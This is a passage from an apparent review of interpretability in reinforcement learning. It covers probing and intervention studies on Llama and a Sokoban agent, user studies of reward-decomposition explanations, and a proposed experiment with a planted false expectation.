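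In the second task, Llama had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. When the researchers removed four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the temporal-difference error, Llama's predictions became much worse. Removing four features with low correlations had little effect.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 names produced by a random walk on a network of 15 points, arranged in three groups of five, and had to predict the next name. Its features matched the SR of this network (highest correlation 0.62) better than the table of one-step probabilities (0.49). They also matched the errors used to learn the SR (0.60) better than a measure of how surprising each step was (0.18). Removing the feature most closely related to the SR errors reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. An accuracy of 24.3% is about the best possible,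 since a random walker on this network usually has four places to go.

These results suggest that Llama's activations contain information about more than the next step, but that information may be about the past rather than the future. In a random walk with no preferred direction, the points that tend to come after a given point are the same ones that tend to come before it. A network that kept a fading record of recently seen names would therefore develop the same structure as one that predicted future visits. A walk that mostly goes clockwise around a ring would distinguish these two possibilities, because the points just visited would differ from the points coming next.

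The removal experiments show that Llama's performance depends on these features, but many kinds of damage make a model perform worse. A feature that is rarely active would be a poor control, because removing it would change little whatever it represented. Removing features that are equally active but unrelated to the temporal-difference error would be more convincing. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the match with Q-learning is imperfect and that their autoencoders are specific to each task, and they suggest repeating the work with other language models.

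### Decoding future moves in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had a more specific idea of what to look for when they studied an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no explicit world model. Its network has three layers and updates its internal state three times before each move.

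For each square, the researchers asked from which direction the agent would next enter it, if ever, and in which direction it would next push a box off it, if ever. The answers resemble SR entries, since a square the agent will never enter has no future visits. They add a direction but leave out when and how often the agent visits.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes to predict the answers from the activations at each square, and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes trained on the raw picture of the board did much worse, so the probes trained on activations probably weren't working out the agent's route by themselves. The smallest probes were also unlikely to do this because each had only 160 adjustable numbers.

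When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some examples, the agent's activations first encoded a short, blocked route and then a longer one that worked. The researchers see this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, although they base this interpretation on selected examples.

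They also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait, as expected if the agent was improving its plan. Earlier in training, extra waiting time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the same stage as the probes became accurate.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses this information by editing it. A probe has a direction in activation space for each possible answer, such as "never" or "from the left". Adding one of these directions to the activations for a square should make the agent act as if that answer were true. They built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same goal, then added the "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. A trial counted as a success only if the agent took the long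 route and solved the puzzle. The table gives success rates for 200 puzzles of each type, averaged over five probes or five sets of random directions of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
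| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In some cases the random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route in any way. The probe directions still worked much better, especially in the third layer. In several examples, the researchers also decoded the agent's plan after the edit and found that it had switched to the long route, which suggests that the edits changed the plan as well as the next move.

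Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. There is strong evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

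### Correlation, decoding and intervention

A correlation shows only that an activation varies with some quantity in the situations tested. Decoding the quantity from activations shows more if it works on new episodes and clearly beats a probe on the raw input, because the network must then have made the information easier to read. Neither shows that the agent uses the information. An intervention can show this, and it reveals more when its predicted effect is more specific. If removing a feature makes an agent worse, the feature matters for some reason, but there are far fewer alternative explanations if an edit sends the agent along a particular longer route, as predicted, and it still solves the puzzle.

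A unit's label can be wrong even when intervening on the unit has the expected effect. If a robot has only seen crowded stairs, switching on a unit that responds to crowds can make the robot turn back, just as switching on a unit that responds to stairs would.

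## Whether the explanations help people

A prediction can be accurate, affect the agent's choices and have the right label, and still not help the person reading it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to show it to people and give them a task that uses it.

### What a user study can measure

Studies most often ask people to predict the agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) notes that these predictions are easy to score but that people may guess right. An agent can also take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so someone who correctly predicts the next one may not know what the goal is. Researchers can instead ask people to name the agent's goal, or to find a change in the situation that would make it act differently.

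Two other tasks are closer to practical decisions: finding the flaw in a faulty robot, as an engineer must, and choosing the better of two robots, as a buyer must. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, cite an earlier study in which people chose between agents more successfully after seeing where the agents' behaviour differed than after seeing a separate summary of each. None of the studies of value components described below asked people to choose between agents.

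Many researchers ask only whether people like an explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants picked the explanations they felt helped them most. They preferred ones that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings show what people prefer, which may differ from what helps them. They also advise researchers to include a group that gets no explanation, since people can learn a lot about an agent by watching it.

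### Reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early study in which 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. One group saw reward bars, which split each action's Q-value into six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the Q-values. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

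Participants then described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.01). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.09).

The agent also had a false expectation that nobody had put there on purpose. It predicted heavy losses from damaging friendly units, although after training it attacked them only when it had no alternative. This happened because the agent learned with Sarsa, whose values include the effects of exploratory moves. Eight participants described the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. If half the participants saw bars and the bars made no difference, all eight would have seen them by chance about 3 times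 in 1,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because Anderson and colleagues highlighted this observation from the 18 kinds they had counted. About 50 other people saw the same bars and didn't mention the problem.

The bars didn't reliably help people predict the next attack. Participants made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that decision, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both explanations found the amount of information confusing. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

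### Identifying what an agent prefers

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people which of two reward sources, such as speeding up or changing lanes, an agent prioritized. They tested 127 people with agents driving on a highway and 159 with agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Half the groups saw still images with reward bars, and the others saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied which situations people saw, using either a policy summary of moments when the agent's choice mattered most or a random sample.

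Reward bars led to more correct answers in both games. Without bars, the policy summary helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars, since a tall bar for changing lanes almost gives away the answer. In Ms. Pac-Man, they had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. The highway result is more convincing because the correct answers there followed from the rewards used in training.

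People could also answer correctly from inaccurate bars, because the bars could show the agent's priorities correctly even if they were wrong about the rewards it would receive. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose predictions for each part of the reward had large errors in earlier tests.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used a similar highway task and added videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In their first study, 115 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three.

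| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Reward bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

The combination worked much better than either part, but 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last. In the same study, 28 people ranked the videos alone first, although the videos led to the fewest correct answers. A designer who relied on these rankings would have dropped the most effective explanation. In the first study, the group with only a policy summary did worst on the task and gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

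### Components compared with Q-values

A study can show that splitting a value into parts helps people only if it includes a group that sees the value unsplit. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) included such a group. Its agent crossed a grid of coloured shapes, some of which were dangerous. A separate predictor for each source of reward learned alongside the agent. A program turned the predictions into sentences, for example that one route passed through regions influenced by "the dangerous blue obstacles".

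The 81 participants had to predict the agent's route in three rounds. In the first round, the researchers decided which shape was dangerous only after each participant had answered, so that everyone's prediction was wrong. The other two rounds measured what people had learned.

| Explanation | People who were right in both rounds |
|---|---|
| Sentences from the separate predictors | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 |
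| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

People shown the predictors did significantly better than those shown no explanation, but not significantly better than those shown the Q-values. The study was too small to settle whether the predictors help more than the Q-values. If the true success rates were 86% and 67%, a study would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

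The sentences also named the dangerous shape, which may have helped as much as the split itself. Each predictor assumes that the agent is trying to reach a particular reward or danger, so a high prediction for a danger means that the agent could get there soon, even if it never would. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors to choose actions, the resulting choices matched the agent's 72% to 76% of the time. People could thus learn something useful from predictions that did not describe the agent's own expected future.

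Many explanations of this kind contrast the agent's choice with an alternative. Narayanan and colleagues tested whether a contrast makes an explanation easier to use, but their explanations were decision trees of whole policies rather than predicted outcomes. A complete tree gave the agent's action in every case, while a contrastive tree gave it only where the agent differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. The analysis included the 51 of 87 people who passed the practice questions.

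People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete one was smaller. The contrastive tree was never significantly better in speed, accuracy or perceived difficulty, even when it was smaller. Remembering the other policy probably took effort. Reward bars avoid that by showing both actions side by side, so this result is at most weak evidence against them.

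### Temporal decomposition with 100 users

Towers, Du and colleagues, who invented Temporal Reward Decomposition, later tested it on people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and had to pick the agent's goal, with a 25% chance of guessing right. Participants also rated how well each kind helped them understand the goal, from 1 to 5.

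| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Temporal decomposition came second, but most of its advantage over guessing came from a single goal. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three about 30% of the time on average. Only that agent had negative rewards, so the sign was enough to identify it. The other agents' rewards also followed different patterns, such as 0.5 at every step for the agent trying to survive and 1 for each dot for the dot-eating agent. The chart should therefore have contained clues to these goals too, but most participants couldn't interpret them. The chart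 didn't name the sources of the rewards, so the result is weak evidence about whether splitting a value by source helps people.

Ratings were again a poor guide to how well an explanation worked. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, which was far more effective. When they felt very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. For temporal decomposition, confidence had no clear relation to accuracy.

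### Finding out what went wrong

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) gave participants a task closer to an engineer's. They trained agents to make coffee in a small game world that stayed the same throughout training, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agents failed or wasted time. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations.

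All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action. This group found the cause of the agent's mistake 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took about as long. They were also more satisfied and trusted the agent more, so ratings and performance sometimes agree.

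This is good evidence that people can use an agent's expectations to diagnose a failure. But the images came from a model that predicts earlier states from later ones, not from value components. The images also made the task fairly easy, because they could show an object that was missing from the snapshot beside them.

Researchers can also deliberately build a flaw into the agent itself. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes a Space Invaders agent that can't see its own laser cannon. The researchers generated pictures of situations in which this agent would act differently, and the cannon stayed in the same place, as it should if its position doesn't affect the agent's choices.

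### Methods shown only through examples

Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Lin and colleagues left user studies of their embedded self-prediction model to future work, and the only evidence that it helps people comes from cases they chose and interpreted themselves. Yau and colleagues also used their own examples to support belief maps, and Ruggeri and colleagues illustrated their predictions for each future step with a taxi game. None of the user studies above tested a full split by source and time, like the one Kim and colleagues produced for their water tanks.

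Examples like the Cart Pole mirror test can show that an explanation contains evidence of a flaw. But Lin and colleagues knew the agent well, and someone seeing the same bars for the first time might not think to mirror the state.

### A test with a planted error

The central claim is that components help people find false expectations that Q-values don't show. To test it, a researcher could train two robots that avoid the same short route for different reasons. Both use reward decomposition and choose the action with the highest total. Docking gives a reward of 8, falling gives −8, and the discount factor is 0.5. The short route takes one step. The long route takes two and always leads to the dock.

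| Robot | Short route during training | Docking part | Falling part | Q-value, short route | Q-value, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects falls | Docked in 60% of trips, fell in 40% | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Expects a locked door | Docked in 20% of trips, stopped at a locked door in 80% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |

The researcher then puts both robots in a building where the door is open and a gate blocks the stairs. The short route is now safe and worth 4, but both robots still take the long one. Their behaviour and Q-values are identical, and only the parts that make up the Q-values differ.

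Before recruiting participants, the researcher should check that the planted expectation affects the robot's choice. Setting the falling part to zero raises the first robot's Q-value for the short route to 2.4, and the robot should then switch routes.

Participants in both groups see the floor plan, the rewards, a video of the robot, a record of 20 remote-controlled trips along the short route, and the Q-values. One group also sees the parts of the Q-values. Everyone chooses one of three answers: the robot wrongly expects falls, it wrongly expects a locked door, or its expectations are correct. Some cases show the robots in the buildings where they trained, so that the last answer is sometimes right. Otherwise, people could score well by reporting a false expectation whenever they saw a negative bar.

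A careful participant who sees only the Q-values can notice that the robot undervalues the short route but has to guess why, so the best possible average on the planted errors is 50%, compared with 100% for participants who also see the parts. If the true averages were 35% and 60%, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with one planted error per person. Two parts are easy to read, so a second version should hide the false expectation among more of them, such as the 17 in the Tug of War agent.

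The method would fail this test if people with the parts found the planted errors no more often than people with only the Q-values. The researcher should choose in advance the smallest improvement worth having, say 10 percentage points, and recruit enough people for a null result to rule it out. A non-significant difference between two groups of 20 wouldn't rule it out.

More false alarms could also count against the method. Suppose people with the parts find 80% of the planted errors but also report an error in 60% of the cases where the robot is right, while the other group's figures are 45% and 15%. The parts would then mostly have made people more suspicious, and an engineer who followed their reports would often repair robots that had nothing wrong with them.
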